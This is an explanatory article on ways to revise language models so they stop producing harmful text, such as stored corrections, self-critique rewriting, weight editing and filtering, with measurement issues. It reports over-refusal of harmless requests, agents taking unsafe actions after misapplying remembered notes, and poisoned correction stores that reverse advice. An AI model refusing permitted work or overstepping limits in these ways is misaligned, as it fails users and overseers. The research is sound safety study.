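# Revising language models to remove harmful outputs: external corrections, rewriting, weight editing and filtering

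## What it means to revise a language model's output

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Some of that text is harmful, such as insults, threats or instructions for a crime. Revision replaces harmful output with acceptable output. It can change the text itself, the numbers inside the model, or the material it is given before it answers. Filtering removes harmful text without replacing it. A developer can delete the text before training, or a program can block a harmful answer before anyone reads it.

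Take an invented example. Someone asks a model for a note to an upstairs neighbour who plays loud music at night, and the model drafts this:

> I could hear your music until two on four nights this week. I get up at six. Please turn it off at eleven. I know which car is yours, and tyres are expensive.

The first three sentences are what the person wanted. The fourth is a threat, although it contains no swearword and no violent verb.

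### How a model writes, and where its habits come from

The program behind the note is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a strength, and that number is a weight. To write, the program passes the prompt (the request, plus any standing instructions placed before it) through the layers and gets a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. It picks a token, adds it to the text and runs again. Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, write the process as

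$$P(y \mid x, \theta) = P(y_1 \mid x, \theta) \cdot P(y_2 \mid x, y_1, \theta) \cdots P(y_n \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1}, \theta)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer, *θ* the weights, and *y*<sub>1</sub> to *y<sub>n</sub>* the answer's tokens in order. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If "eleven" has probability 0.6 after "Please turn it off at", and a full stop has probability 0.5 after that, the pair has probability 0.3. The model produced the threat about the tyres because this prompt and these weights made those words likely enough to be picked, not because any line of the program's code contains them.

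The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages of training that set a model's weights. In pretraining, developers give the model billions or trillions of examples of text and other material and adjust the weights when its predictions are wrong. The resulting base model has learned from both polite and threatening letters. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Preference training uses human judgements about answers. Most people shown the neighbour note with and without its last sentence would prefer it without, and training then makes answers of the preferred kind more probable. The best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards answers that match people's preferences and penalises those that do not.

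Fine-tuning a very large model in full means storing a complete new set of weights for each purpose. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed storing only a small addition to the weights, called an adapter. They freeze an original grid of weights *W*<sub>0</sub> and train two thin grids, *B* and *A*, whose product they add to it, so the model runs on *W*<sub>0</sub> + *BA*. A grid of 1,000 by 1,000 holds a million weights, while two thin grids of width four hold only 8,000. For GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, the file to store shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The adapter's owner can try a revision and later withdraw it by subtracting the adapter, which restores the original model.

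### Who can reach what

The formula also shows three places to stop an unwanted answer: the prompt *x*, the weights *θ*, and the answer *y* once it exists. A fourth is the training data, which determines *θ*. Not everyone can change all four. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* ranks models by level of access, from an app that only lets people type requests, to an API (a connection through which another company's software sends requests to the model), to weights that anyone can download.

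| Where to intervene | User of a chat app | Company renting the model through an API | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | No | No | Yes, before training |
| Weights | No | Only by fine-tuning, if the developer offers it | Yes |
| Prompt | The request | The request and the standing instructions | Yes |
| Finished answer | Can edit it by hand | Can rewrite or block it before its customers see it | Yes, in its own products |

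Si and colleagues make a similar technical distinction. Methods that change the prompt work through an API, while methods that access the model's internal signals or alter its token probabilities need the weights. Anyone who has a finished answer can change it, since it is only text.

Publishing the weights gives everyone else what is listed in the right-hand column of the table, except the training data. Anyone who downloads the model can edit it, and the developer cannot monitor what they do or recall the copies. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a developer who later finds a flaw can publish a fix but cannot make anyone install it. They also warn that fine-tuning on harmless data can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards. A company that adapts a model to write better tenancy letters may also bring back the harmful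 output about the tyres.

### Five treatments of one note

A stored correction changes the prompt. Suppose an earlier user objected to a similar letter and saved the line "A complaint should not threaten the person or his property." When the new request arrives, a search program finds that line and puts it in front of the request, and the model then writes a new note. *Revision Transformers* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) describes a system for moral questions that works this way. In the paper's example, the program puts "Traveling by plane is bad for the environment" before the question "Should I travel by plane?" The model's weights don't change, so if the search finds nothing close enough to the request, the model writes the threat again.

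To rewrite a draft, a separate model or adapter, called a corrector, takes the question and the draft and returns a revised answer. Here, it could keep the first three sentences and replace the last with "If it goes on, I will write to the landlord." The person gets a usable note, but rewriting requires a second round of computing and depends on the corrector recognizing a threat that contains no threatening words.

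Weight editing would make the model unlikely to write the tyre sentence in the first place. An engineer takes the request, the bad note and a good one, and makes a small, targeted change to the weights so that the good note becomes more likely. Every later user benefits, with no store to search and no second model to run. But the model also uses those weights to write crime fiction and stern letters to landlords and to do arithmetic, and the change may affect any of these.

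Data filtering happens months earlier, before the model is trained. The developer runs a classifier, a model that takes a text and returns a label or a score, over the training data and deletes the letters that contain threats. A model trained on what remains may be less likely to write about the neighbour's tyres. Filtering doesn't change a model that already exists, and Friedrich and colleagues note that most people who use language models lack the resources to train one.

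An output filter uses a classifier to score the model's draft. If the score passes a threshold, the person sees only a notice that the answer is unavailable, and loses the three good sentences along with the bad one. Otherwise, the person receives the whole note, including the bad sentence about tyres.

### Measuring success

Most of the numbers researchers use to compare these treatments come from classifiers. A toxicity score, usually between 0 and 1, rates how offensive a text is. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which a model gives a harmful answer. It is called an attack because researchers often wrap these requests in text meant to get round the safeguards. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates edited models by defence success, the share of harmful requests for which a classifier labels the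 answer safe. Attack success and defence success add up to 100% when they are measured with the same requests and the same classifier.

Over-refusal is the opposite fault, in which a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety tests, gives the example "How to kill a Python process", which is a routine programming question. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) computes the over-refusal rate as the share of harmless requests that the model refuses, and counts an answer as a refusal if its opening resembles a stock refusal phrase. General ability is performance on ordinary tasks unrelated to the behaviour being corrected, such as school subjects, programming or science questions.

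None of these is enough on its own. In an example with invented figures, four models each receive ten harmful requests, ten harmless requests containing alarming words, and ten quiz questions.

| Model | Attack success | Defence success | Over-refusal | Quiz answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Refuses whenever an alarming word appears | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
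| Repeats one word endlessly | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Refuses most harmful requests and few others | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The first three models get perfect safety scores, while the only usable model ranks last. A test for over-refusal reveals the second model's fault. The third passes that test because it repeats a word instead of giving a stock refusal, and only the quiz reveals its fault. Dong and colleagues quote a real example from an edited model, "Car. Car. Car. Car", and report that safety classifiers typically let such output through. This collapse into repetition or nonsense is called degeneration.

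One remedy is to use Youden's J, which is the share of harmful requests refused minus the share of harmless requests refused. The model that refuses everything gets 1 − 1 = 0, and the last model in the table gets 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. *RefusalBench* (2026) applies J to prompts about biological research and shows that a higher refusal rate does not always mean a higher J. Kimi K2.6 refused most often of the models tested but had a J near zero. Grok 4.20 had a higher J than Claude Opus 4.7 while refusing about half as often.

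A low attack success rate does not imply a high refusal rate. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), the model GPT-6-Luna gave harmful answers to 2.7% of plainly worded harmful requests but explicitly refused only 46%, so it did neither about half the time. The study also put models inside software for scientific work and measured both their safety and their general ability. One of these programs, DrugAgent, raised the attack success rate by 70 percentage points and lowered accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, by 34 points. Because safety and ability can fall together, a loss of ability does not show that a model has become safer.

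It is unsettled whether safer models generally refuse more harmless requests. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports a strong rank correlation between the two across models (0.836, where 1 is perfect agreement). Models in the Qwen 3.5 family scored 98–99% on its safety measure but gave a real answer to only 78–84% of harmless prompts. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), which tested 72 models, reports practically no correlation (−0.099) and a mean over-refusal rate of 11.9%. Different prompts may account for much of the gap. *SSP-Bench* uses questions close to the boundary of what is harmful, where a cautious model is most likely to refuse by mistake, while the other benchmark uses instructions to a care robot. If so, interpreting an over-refusal rate requires looking at the prompts used to measure it.

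### RealToxicityPrompts and the trouble with a borrowed ruler

Much of this way of measuring comes from *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020). The researchers took 100,000 sentences from web pages, cut each in half, and had a model complete each first half 25 times. Perspective API, a free toxicity classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, scored the completions, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as toxic. The researchers averaged each prompt's highest toxicity score and calculated the chance of at least one toxic completion in 25. For GPT-3, that chance was 87% after toxic openings and still 50% after innocuous ones.

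They also tried early remedies on the smaller GPT-2, which started at 48% on innocuous openings. Banning a list of bad words lowered the figure only to 43%, while further training on non-toxic text lowered it to 23%. Using a classifier to steer the model as it wrote lowered it to 17%, but took 14 seconds per completion instead of 0.2.

These results concern models from 2018 to 2020, and the classifier used to measure toxicity, Perspective, has held up less well than the study design. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Jigsaw retrained the classifier without announcing every change, and when other researchers rescored the same RealToxicityPrompts collection with a later version, the number of prompts labelled toxic fell by a net 49%. Gehman and colleagues had interpreted the score as a probability of toxicity,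 but Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw scaled it to an artificial mixture of texts, half of them toxic, so it is a poor guide to how common harm is in real texts. The classifier also overrated the toxicity of African-American English and of sentences that merely named a minority identity, a bias already acknowledged in the 2020 paper.

Developers used Perspective both to filter training data and to grade the models trained on it, so models scored well when they reproduced Perspective's errors. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day. After that, nobody will be able to rerun the old scores, and toxicity scores from the years when Perspective was in use are best compared only with others in the same paper.

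### Four positions

Advocates of stored corrections argue that values differ between people and change over time, so users should be able to add and delete corrections without retraining. Advocates of rewriting argue that a bad draft is often mostly good, and that repairing it serves the person better than withholding it. Those who favour weight editing want the fix inside the model, so that it needs no extra machinery when it answers. Those who favour filtering want to keep harmful text from reaching the model or harmful answers from reaching the reader. For models with published weights, they can cite *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which calls training-data filtering the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release.

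Approaches to revision differ on several questions. Should a developer who finds a threatening letter in the training data delete it, or keep it with a correction attached? When a draft is risky, should the user get a repaired version, a refusal or nothing? Does editing the weights remove the model's disposition to threaten, or only suppress it on the prompts that developers tested? How much does each method reduce the model's ordinary competence?

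## Storing corrections outside the model: the Revision Transformer

In 2022, Friedrich and colleagues built the Revision Transformer, a system of stored corrections, and presented it the following year at ECAI, a European conference on artificial intelligence. They call the store of corrections the revision engine.

### The case for an editable store

People disagree about moral questions, such as whether it is wrong to take a short flight when the train would be better for the climate. A developer who trains a single answer into a model's weights favours one side of such disagreements. Friedrich and colleagues give the example of Delphi, a model that other researchers retrained on a large collection of moral judgements. Delphi's answers mostly match the views of the people who supplied the judgements, which doesn't help users who disagree with them. Values also change over the years, while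 the weights continue to reflect the original training data.

Most users can't afford to retrain a model for each group and each decade, but a store of sentences costs almost nothing to change. Its owner can read it, delete a line she no longer believes, or replace the whole file with someone else's. Friedrich and colleagues imagine a public hub where communities would share theirs. Unlike with altered weights, the program can also show the user which entry it retrieved, so she can see why an answer changed.

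Users need to add corrections to the store only where they disagree with the model. For example, when the researchers asked T5, a language model from Google, "Should I kill people?", it gave an acceptable answer without any correction.

### From question to answer

The program first turns the question and every stored entry into an embedding, a long list of numbers. A second language model computes these lists so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. The program then compares the question with each entry by cosine similarity:

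$$\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{e}_i)=\frac{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{e}_i}{\lVert\mathbf{q}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{e}_i\rVert}$$

Here **q** is the embedding of the question and **e**<sub>i</sub> that of entry number *i*. The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The rest takes four steps:

1. The program discards every entry whose similarity does not exceed a threshold *t*, which Friedrich and colleagues set at 0.875.
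2. From what remains it takes the *c* most similar entries. In the main experiments *c* is 1, so only the closest entry counts.
3. It puts that entry in front of the question, either as a plain statement or as an earlier question with its answer, and the language model writes a reply.
4. If no entry passes the threshold, the model answers unaided and the program tells the user that it found nothing, so that she can write an entry. She can also add or change one whenever an answer is wrong.

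An empty search shows that the store has no relevant correction, but the model may still be confident in its answer, rightly or wrongly. Friedrich and colleagues are therefore too generous when they describe an empty search as a sign of the model's uncertainty.

Their worked example uses one entry, "Aircrafts pollute the environment", and three questions:

| Similarity to the entry | Question | Answer without the entry | Answer with the entry |
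|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | Do aircrafts pollute the environment? | No | Yes, they are a major source of air pollution |
| 0.90 | Are aircrafts bad for the environment? | No, they are good for it | Yes, they are bad for it |
| 0.69 | What is the fastest option to travel to New York? | A direct flight | Flying |

The questions that scored 0.94 and 0.90 pass the threshold, and the entry reverses both answers. The New York question would fail it, so the researchers switched the threshold off to see whether an irrelevant entry would spoil the answer. It did not, and they conclude that the model itself can determine whether an entry is relevant. This is an easy test, because pollution has no bearing on how fast flying is.

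### The experiment, and five points that need explaining

In the main test, the researchers tried T0, a version of T5 trained further to follow instructions, on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of moral judgements about everyday situations. They used only the items that ask for agreement or disagreement. A program sorted T0's replies into approval or disapproval and compared them with the recorded judgements.

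The researchers simulated users with data normally set aside for training and tuning models, so no actual users took part. In one run, they loaded all the training examples into the store. In another, they kept only the examples that helped T0 answer a separate validation set correctly, which cut the store to 7.5% of its full size. Finally, they added entries from the validation set where the search had found nothing.

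| Store | Entries | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (T0 alone) | 0 | 63% |
| All training examples | 398,468 | 86% |
| Selected examples | 29,825 | 86% |
| Selected examples plus additions | 32,912 | 91% |

A gain of 23 points without any training is large, and the small store did as well as the full one. With the selected store, about 5,000 of the 40,000 test questions had no entry above the threshold. Friedrich and colleagues report that the additions in the last step supplied context for another 3,000 examples and raised accuracy from 86% to 91%.

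Those 3,000 cases cannot account for the whole rise under any ordinary assumption. A rise of five points on 40,000 questions means 2,000 more correct answers. If T0 alone answered 63% of the 3,000 correctly, it got 1,110 wrong, and correcting all of them would add 2.8 points. Rounding in the published percentages could mean the actual rise was only a little over four points, but that is still more than 2.8. To gain the full five points from these questions, T0 would have had to go from 33% correct on them, which is worse than a coin toss, to 100%.

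A likelier source is the questions that already had an entry. Because the program uses only the closest entry, a new one can displace an old one that was a worse match. Suppose that T0 scores 63% on questions without an entry. Then the 86% result implies about 89% accuracy on the 35,000 questions that had one, and the 91% result implies more than 92% on 38,000. So the additions probably improved existing matches as well as filling gaps. This is encouraging for the method, but it also means that each new entry can change the answers to questions the user had already settled. In a store with less consistent entries, those changes could be for the worse.

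The consistency of this store also makes the method look better than it would in real use. The entries and the test questions come from the same collection, so seven in eight questions had a very close match. A real user would start with no corrections and T0's score of 63%. At ten corrections a day, she would need about eight years to match the store's 29,825 entries.

The task also differs from preventing harmful text. T0 had to approve or disapprove of an action, and a model that disapproves of threats may still write one. The request for the neighbour's note mentions loud music and late nights, while the correction that would help concerns threats to people and property. It is unclear whether the embeddings of those two sentences would be close enough to meet the 0.875 threshold.

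### Finding the right entry

Similar wording is a poor guide to which correction applies. This matters for *MemPrompt* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022), a system slightly older than the Revision Transformer that pairs GPT-3 with a memory of its misunderstandings. GPT-3 gives an answer and a sentence stating how it interpreted the question. If that interpretation is wrong, the user corrects it, and the program stores the correction under the question. When one user asked for a word similar to "good", GPT-3 interpreted the request as being about sound and answered "wood". The user explained that she meant similar in meaning, and the program added her explanation to her next question of that kind. She didn't need to know the right answer, because she was correcting only the interpretation of her request.

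On 1,000 moral questions, the memory raised accuracy from 48.3% to 60.0% when the feedback named a category such as loyalty or harm, and from 34.4% to 45.2% when the feedback was a free sentence. This feedback too came from a dataset, not from people. With an ordinary search by sentence similarity, the free-sentence score reached only 38.5%, so the improved search accounted for well over half of the gain. Madaan and colleagues explain why with two situations that share almost no words but both involve lying to someone in authority: filling in a false time sheet at work, and telling one's parents that one is studying while at a party. The improved search has a model write the feedback it would expect for a new question, then looks for stored feedback that resembles it.

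The program could still retrieve the wrong note. One person wrote of looking up a former girlfriend online and feeling great because she was less pretty than before. The program retrieved a note about looking at someone's social media instead of the one about judging people by their appearance, and GPT-3 generated an approving response.

*Align on the Fly* (2023), a system that retrieves written laws and moral rules for each question, had the same problem. The paper reports that most models did better when the researchers gave them the correct rule than when the search program chose it. The laws were all Chinese, and the search adds time and computing to every question.

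Models have improved enormously since then, but retrieval remains difficult. Vahdat and Vaezipoor (2026), in *Decision Context*, tested whether an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, applies a correction given about one company when it later works on another. Claude Opus 4.7 did so 55% of the time when the program stored past sessions in pieces and retrieved the most similar ones. One stored instruction was to put "USD" next to amounts of money, which a similarity search misses because it has nothing in common with a request about a firm called Beta Inc. Their system sorts rules when saving them. It includes rules about format at the start of every conversation, and retrieves others when the agent reaches a point in its work that resembles the one where the original mistake could have been prevented. With this and several other changes, compliance reached 95%. The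 71 scenarios cover financial analysis and customer support, and the same two researchers wrote both the system and the test, so the result is weak evidence about safety. But a rule against threats is similar to the "USD" rule, because it should apply to letters on any subject.

### Getting the model to follow it

Retrieving the right correction achieves nothing if the model ignores it. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, tested this directly with a system called SERAC. It has a store of corrections, a classifier that estimates whether a question falls within the scope of any of them, and a small second model that takes over when one does:

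$$\tilde f(x)=\begin{cases} f_{\text{base}}(x) & \text{if } \beta<0.5\\ h(z^{*},x) & \text{if } \beta\ge 0.5\end{cases}$$

In this formula *x* is the question, *z*<sup>*</sup> the stored correction most likely to apply, and *β* the classifier's estimate that it does apply. If *β* is below 0.5, the original model *f*<sub>base</sub> answers without using the correction. Otherwise the second model *h*, trained to answer in line with a given correction, answers from the correction and the question. In one demonstration, a small chatbot had said it didn't trust vaccines. After a user stored a line asking for positive sentiment on that topic, the replies became "they're great!"

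Mitchell and colleagues also built a version without the second model. It used the same classifier to pick the correction, then put the correction in the original model's prompt. This is nearly the design of the Revision Transformer. The comparison measures edit success on four tasks. For the factual tasks, edit success is the share of affected questions that the system answered correctly. For opinions, it is a score for taking the requested side while staying on topic.

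| Task | Correction placed in the prompt | SERAC |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded factual questions | 0.487 | 0.986 |
| Harder factual questions that need an inference | 0.278 | 0.913 |
| Fact-checking | 0.627 | 0.877 |
| Opinions in conversation | 0.506 | 0.991 |

Both systems chose corrections the same way, so the gap arose because the original models often answered as if the correction were absent. These models were small, with at most 770 million weights, and had no general training in following instructions. T0 had that training, which probably explains why a plain prompt worked for Friedrich and colleagues. A gap this large should not be expected with a 2026 model.

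Another method compared with SERAC looked for a stored question whose internal representation was close enough to that of the new question, then repeated the stored answer word for word. It used neither a second model nor the prompt. It scored 0.944 on reworded questions and 0.515 on the harder ones. The Revision Transformer's test questions had close matches in the store, with the recorded answers attached, so T0 could have gained many of its points by copying. Measuring how much it did beyond copying would require questions whose answers must be inferred from the correction.

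Most of SERAC's remaining errors came from its classifier. On the harder factual questions, the classifier recognised that a correction applied in 98.5% of the easy cases but only 85.5% of the difficult ones. Given the right correction, the second model answered 98.7% of the difficult cases correctly. Part of the problem was the classifier's use of embeddings, which barely differ between a sentence about 105,000 deaths and one about 111,000. A slower classifier that reads the question and the correction together did better. SERAC's extra models must also be trained on a dataset of example corrections, which someone with only a text file of opinions does not have.

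The wording of a correction matters even with current models. Vahdat and Vaezipoor found that the agent often ignored corrections in the user's original words but followed those that a model had rewritten as direct orders. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) reports that systems using summaries prepared in advance repeated outdated facts on most test items, even with the correction in the prompt. The only change that helped a lot was wording the correction so that it named the question it answered.

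### Safety rules, and too much obedience

The newest systems have the opposite fault. Capable models tend to apply safety rules in their prompts too broadly. In *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote a document of 107 safety rules in 21 categories and gave it to models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. When a program retrieved rules and added them to every prompt, as a revision engine would, the models matched harmless requests to prohibited categories and refused them. The researchers therefore let the model decide when to look up a rule. They trained it by rewarding safe answers and helpful replies to harmless questions, and gave extra weight to whichever choice, looking up a rule or not, was rarer in a batch.

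| Qwen3-4B | Safety | Over-refusal, all five tests | Over-refusal without OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 65.7% | 6.0% | 2.6% |
| Looks up rules, no training | 92.8% | 23.4% | 9.5% |
| Looks up rules, after training | 98.9% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

On the published averages, the trained model is far safer and refuses no more harmless requests than before. The results in the last column, calculated from the paper's figures for each test, are less favorable. Over-refusal fell from 19.8% to 6.0% on the hard test set of OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that look harmful, but Wang and colleagues took their harmless training prompts from the same collection. On the other four tests, over-refusal more than doubled. The researchers also used one classifier, Qwen3-Guard, both to assign rewards in training and to grade the results, which risks the same problem that Perspective had. The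 rise in safety is too large to dismiss on these grounds, but the claim that it came without increasing over-refusal is weaker.

An entry that describes when to *allow* a request may help more than another prohibition. Each entry in *Membrane* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes both what makes a type of request harmful and what makes a similar-looking one acceptable. Under an entry about weapons requests presented as fiction, for example, the guard blocks requests for operational detail but allows a discussion of defensive safety procedures. The program files entries by the trick a request uses rather than by its subject, so one entry can cover many topics. After a similarity search, a model reads each candidate entry and discards those that do not apply.

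On AgentHarm, which pairs harmful agent tasks with harmless counterparts, Membrane refused 7–14% of the harmless tasks, while earlier guards with a memory refused 28–53%. Membrane built its store from only 32 pairs of harmful and harmless requests. Like the revision approach, it has an editable store, but it uses the store to decide whether to block a request, so a user who triggers it gets a refusal rather than a revised answer.

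Stored examples can also show a model where a rule stops applying. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) compares written safety rules to statutes and worked cases to precedents. It reports that training models to reason with cases made them less harmful and less likely to refuse harmless requests. Friedrich and colleagues stored question-and-answer entries that were cases in this sense, though they chose the format because it was convenient for prompting.

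None of this protects a user when an agent misapplies her own harmless notes. *The Memory Trap* (2026) describes a user who tells an agent to skip confirmation during a routine clean-up. The agent later applies that instruction to riskier work, such as changes to a payment configuration. With such notes in memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took unsafe actions in 35–81% of episodes, compared with almost none without them. No attacker was involved. Sometimes the agent had written the note too broadly, and sometimes it overgeneralised from an exact transcript. These results make the New York example, in which T0 sensibly ignored an irrelevant entry, less reassuring.

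### Who writes the entries

The Revision Transformer works best when its user wants to be corrected. Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge that someone with bad intentions could reverse the advice in an entry, replacing a condemnation with a recommendation. The search would retrieve the reversed entry as reliably as before, because it would be just as similar to the question. Friedrich and colleagues call for tools to detect such entries but do not supply any. Madaan and colleagues likewise assumed that nobody would give hostile feedback, and warned that in practice somebody will.

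This problem gets worse as models follow corrections more reliably. The wording trick in *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* worked nearly as well for false corrections as for true ones. Choi and colleagues' results are more encouraging. When they planted hostile entries in Membrane's store, the attack success rate changed by less than one percentage point. Unlike a personal text file, Membrane checks every new entry for structure and duplicates before saving it. Nobody else appears to have repeated the test yet, and attackers who know the defence usually get past it more often than its designers do in their own tests.

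Honest users' corrections can also conflict. Vahdat and Vaezipoor record who made each correction. When corrections conflict, the program follows the rule of the person asking. If that person has no rule, it follows the majority, and if there is no majority, it adds nothing. This fits the original argument about differing values, at least for questions like how to report revenue, but the program would also follow the rule of a user who prefers threatening letters.

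One attraction of a readable store is that someone who opens the file can easily delete a bad entry. But many agents now write their own notes, and users correct them by talking. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) examines claims that an agent accepted from its user and saved, which then led to failures in later conversations. Two messages asking for changes to the notes cut the failure rate from 35.3% to 29.9% in one agent and from 36.5% to 30.9% in another, and worked better than taking the claim back in conversation. Yet about three-quarters of the claims were still in the notes afterwards. A single strong instruction not to save the claim worked as well as the two later corrections.

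Friedrich and colleagues accept that some values, such as a general moral code, should not be open to this kind of revision. They would have developers put these values into the weights through an organised update and leave contested matters to the store. They do not say who should decide which values belong where. The division also depends on who controls the store. A company that rents out a model can keep the safety rules on its own servers, where customers cannot change them, but users who control the store themselves can delete the rule that forbids the sentence about the tyres.

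## Rewriting the answer after it has been drafted

A stored correction works only if the model follows it. Rewriting instead uses a corrector to inspect and repair the model's draft, leaving the model itself unchanged. It therefore works on models whose weights are closed, and one corrector can repair drafts from many models. A company that rents a model can keep its corrector when the developer releases a new version. Safety training can weaken a model's other skills, which a corrector avoids if it returns good drafts unchanged.

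The corrector has to detect a bad draft and repair it without spoiling the good parts, while the user waits. The easiest corrector to obtain is the model that wrote the draft.

### Asking the model to criticise itself

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), researchers at the AI company Anthropic started with a model that they had trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm. They then ran it through a loop:

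1. The model answers a request designed to draw out something harmful.
2. A program tells the model to criticise its answer according to one principle from a written list, the constitution.
3. The program asks the model to rewrite the answer in light of the criticism.
4. The revision replaces the draft, and the program repeats steps 2 and 3 with another principle, drawn at random.

The criticism of the note to the neighbour might be that its last sentence hints at damage to his car, and the revision would leave that sentence out.

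Users of the finished model never see this exchange. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the revisions, mixed with helpful answers to ordinary requests, so that it would write an acceptable answer at the first attempt. The extra computing is needed only once, during training. In a further stage, a model compared pairs of answers according to the principles, and its choices replaced human judgements about harm in reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers rated the resulting model at least as good as one trained with human labels for harmlessness.

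The first revision usually removed most of the harm, and later ones made smaller improvements. Harmlessness scores rose with each revision, while helpfulness scores fell. Criticizing an answer before revising it made it more harmless than revising it directly, although many of the criticisms were inaccurate or overstated. Perhaps being asked for criticism makes the model more cautious in general, whether or not it has found the actual fault. That would also explain why the answers became less helpful.

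### Learning from chains of edits

Anthropic's loop requires a model that can follow an instruction to criticise an answer. In *Second Thoughts are Best*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2022) taught GPT-2, a much weaker model, to revise by training it on edits. Their data paired everyday situations with a bad response and a good one. They put both the situation and the bad response in the input, so that the model practised correcting the bad response, whereas ordinary fine-tuning would use only the situation.

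An algorithm works out how to turn the bad response into the good one by inserting, deleting and replacing single tokens. Each operation has a cost, and the algorithm looks for the cheapest chain:

$$D(i,j)=\min\begin{cases}D(i-1,j)+c_{\text{del}}\\ D(i,j-1)+c_{\text{ins}}\\ D(i-1,j-1)+c_{\text{rep}}\,[s_i\neq t_j]\end{cases}$$

*D*(*i*, *j*) is the lowest cost of turning the first *i* tokens of the bad response into the first *j* tokens of the good one. The square bracket is 1 if the tokens at those positions, *s<sub>i</sub>* and *t<sub>j</sub>*, differ and 0 if they match. For example, if each word is a token and every operation costs 1, the lowest-cost chain of edits from "I will slash your tyres" to "I will call the landlord" is three replacements, for a total of 3. If a replacement costs 2, deleting three words and inserting three others costs the same as replacing them, and the algorithm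 may return a different chain. The researchers used five sets of costs to get several chains from each pair. They turned the chains into sentences and trained GPT-2 to write out the edits followed by the good response.

The resulting answers were moral but often generic. To fix this, Liu and colleagues paired situations with good responses to other situations, trained a classifier to distinguish these mismatched pairs from matching ones, and used its output as a reward in reinforcement learning. Participants recruited online then rated how much each edited response improved on the original, from 1 (not at all) to 7.

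| Method | Moral Stories | MIC | ETHICS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 trained on good responses only | 2.70 | 2.51 | 3.90 |
| GPT-3, prompted | 3.28 | 3.02 | 2.96 |
| InstructGPT, prompted | 4.20 | 3.92 | 3.06 |
| GPT-2 trained on edits, without the reward | 3.80 | 4.87 | 3.86 |
| GPT-2 trained on edits, with the reward | 4.85 | 5.48 | 5.57 |

The edit-trained GPT-2's lead is impressive for a model with about 345 million weights, against 175 billion for GPT-3 and 1.3 billion for this version of InstructGPT, but the test favours it. Every model was given a bad response as input, and the edit-trained model had been trained on such inputs, while the model trained only on good responses had not. The results for GPT-3 and InstructGPT also depended on the researchers' choice of prompt.

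A written chain of edits also lets a person change one word in the chain and have the model finish the rest. When annotators did this with faulty responses, the corrected versions scored between 5.16 and 5.28, while responses from re-prompting InstructGPT scored between 3.47 and 4.62.

The ratings depended partly on the raters' politics. Each step towards the Republican end of a seven-point scale of party affiliation went with a score 0.16 lower, or almost a full point from one end to the other. As values change, the owner of a revision engine would only have to edit a file, while Liu and colleagues also concede that they would have to retrain their model.

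### Rewinding before the answer is finished

A language model normally cannot take back a token, so an unfortunate phrase early in an answer influences everything after it. *RAIN* (2023), short for Rewindable Auto-regressive Inference, lets the model backtrack without changing its weights. It treats the possible continuations of an answer as a tree in which each node is a short run of tokens. The model writes a run and evaluates it, and if the evaluation is poor, the program can go back and try another branch. With the neighbour's note, the model might write "I know which car is yours" and give it a low score, and the program could then return to the end of the third sentence.

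RAIN uses computation on branches it later discards, and it needs more access to the model than a corrector that works on finished text. Si and colleagues group it with methods that use a model's token probabilities, and they found that such methods improved safety only modestly.

### When a model misses its own fault

RAIN and Anthropic's loop both depend on the model's ability to recognise harm in its own writing. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this ability in *Aligner*, while building a separate corrector. They gave four models the prompts from *Constitutional AI* when the models were answering, without further training, and also tried another self-critique method. Each figure in the table is the percentage of comparisons in which a judge found the revised answer less harmful than the draft, minus the percentage in which it found the revision more harmful.

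| Model that wrote the draft | Constitutional AI prompts | Self-critique | Separate corrector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +9.7 | +15.3 | +26.9 |
| Alpaca2-7B | +24.1 | +14.4 | +58.9 |
| Beaver-7B | +7.7 | −11.6 | +9.0 |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | +27.4 | +11.1 | +19.5 |

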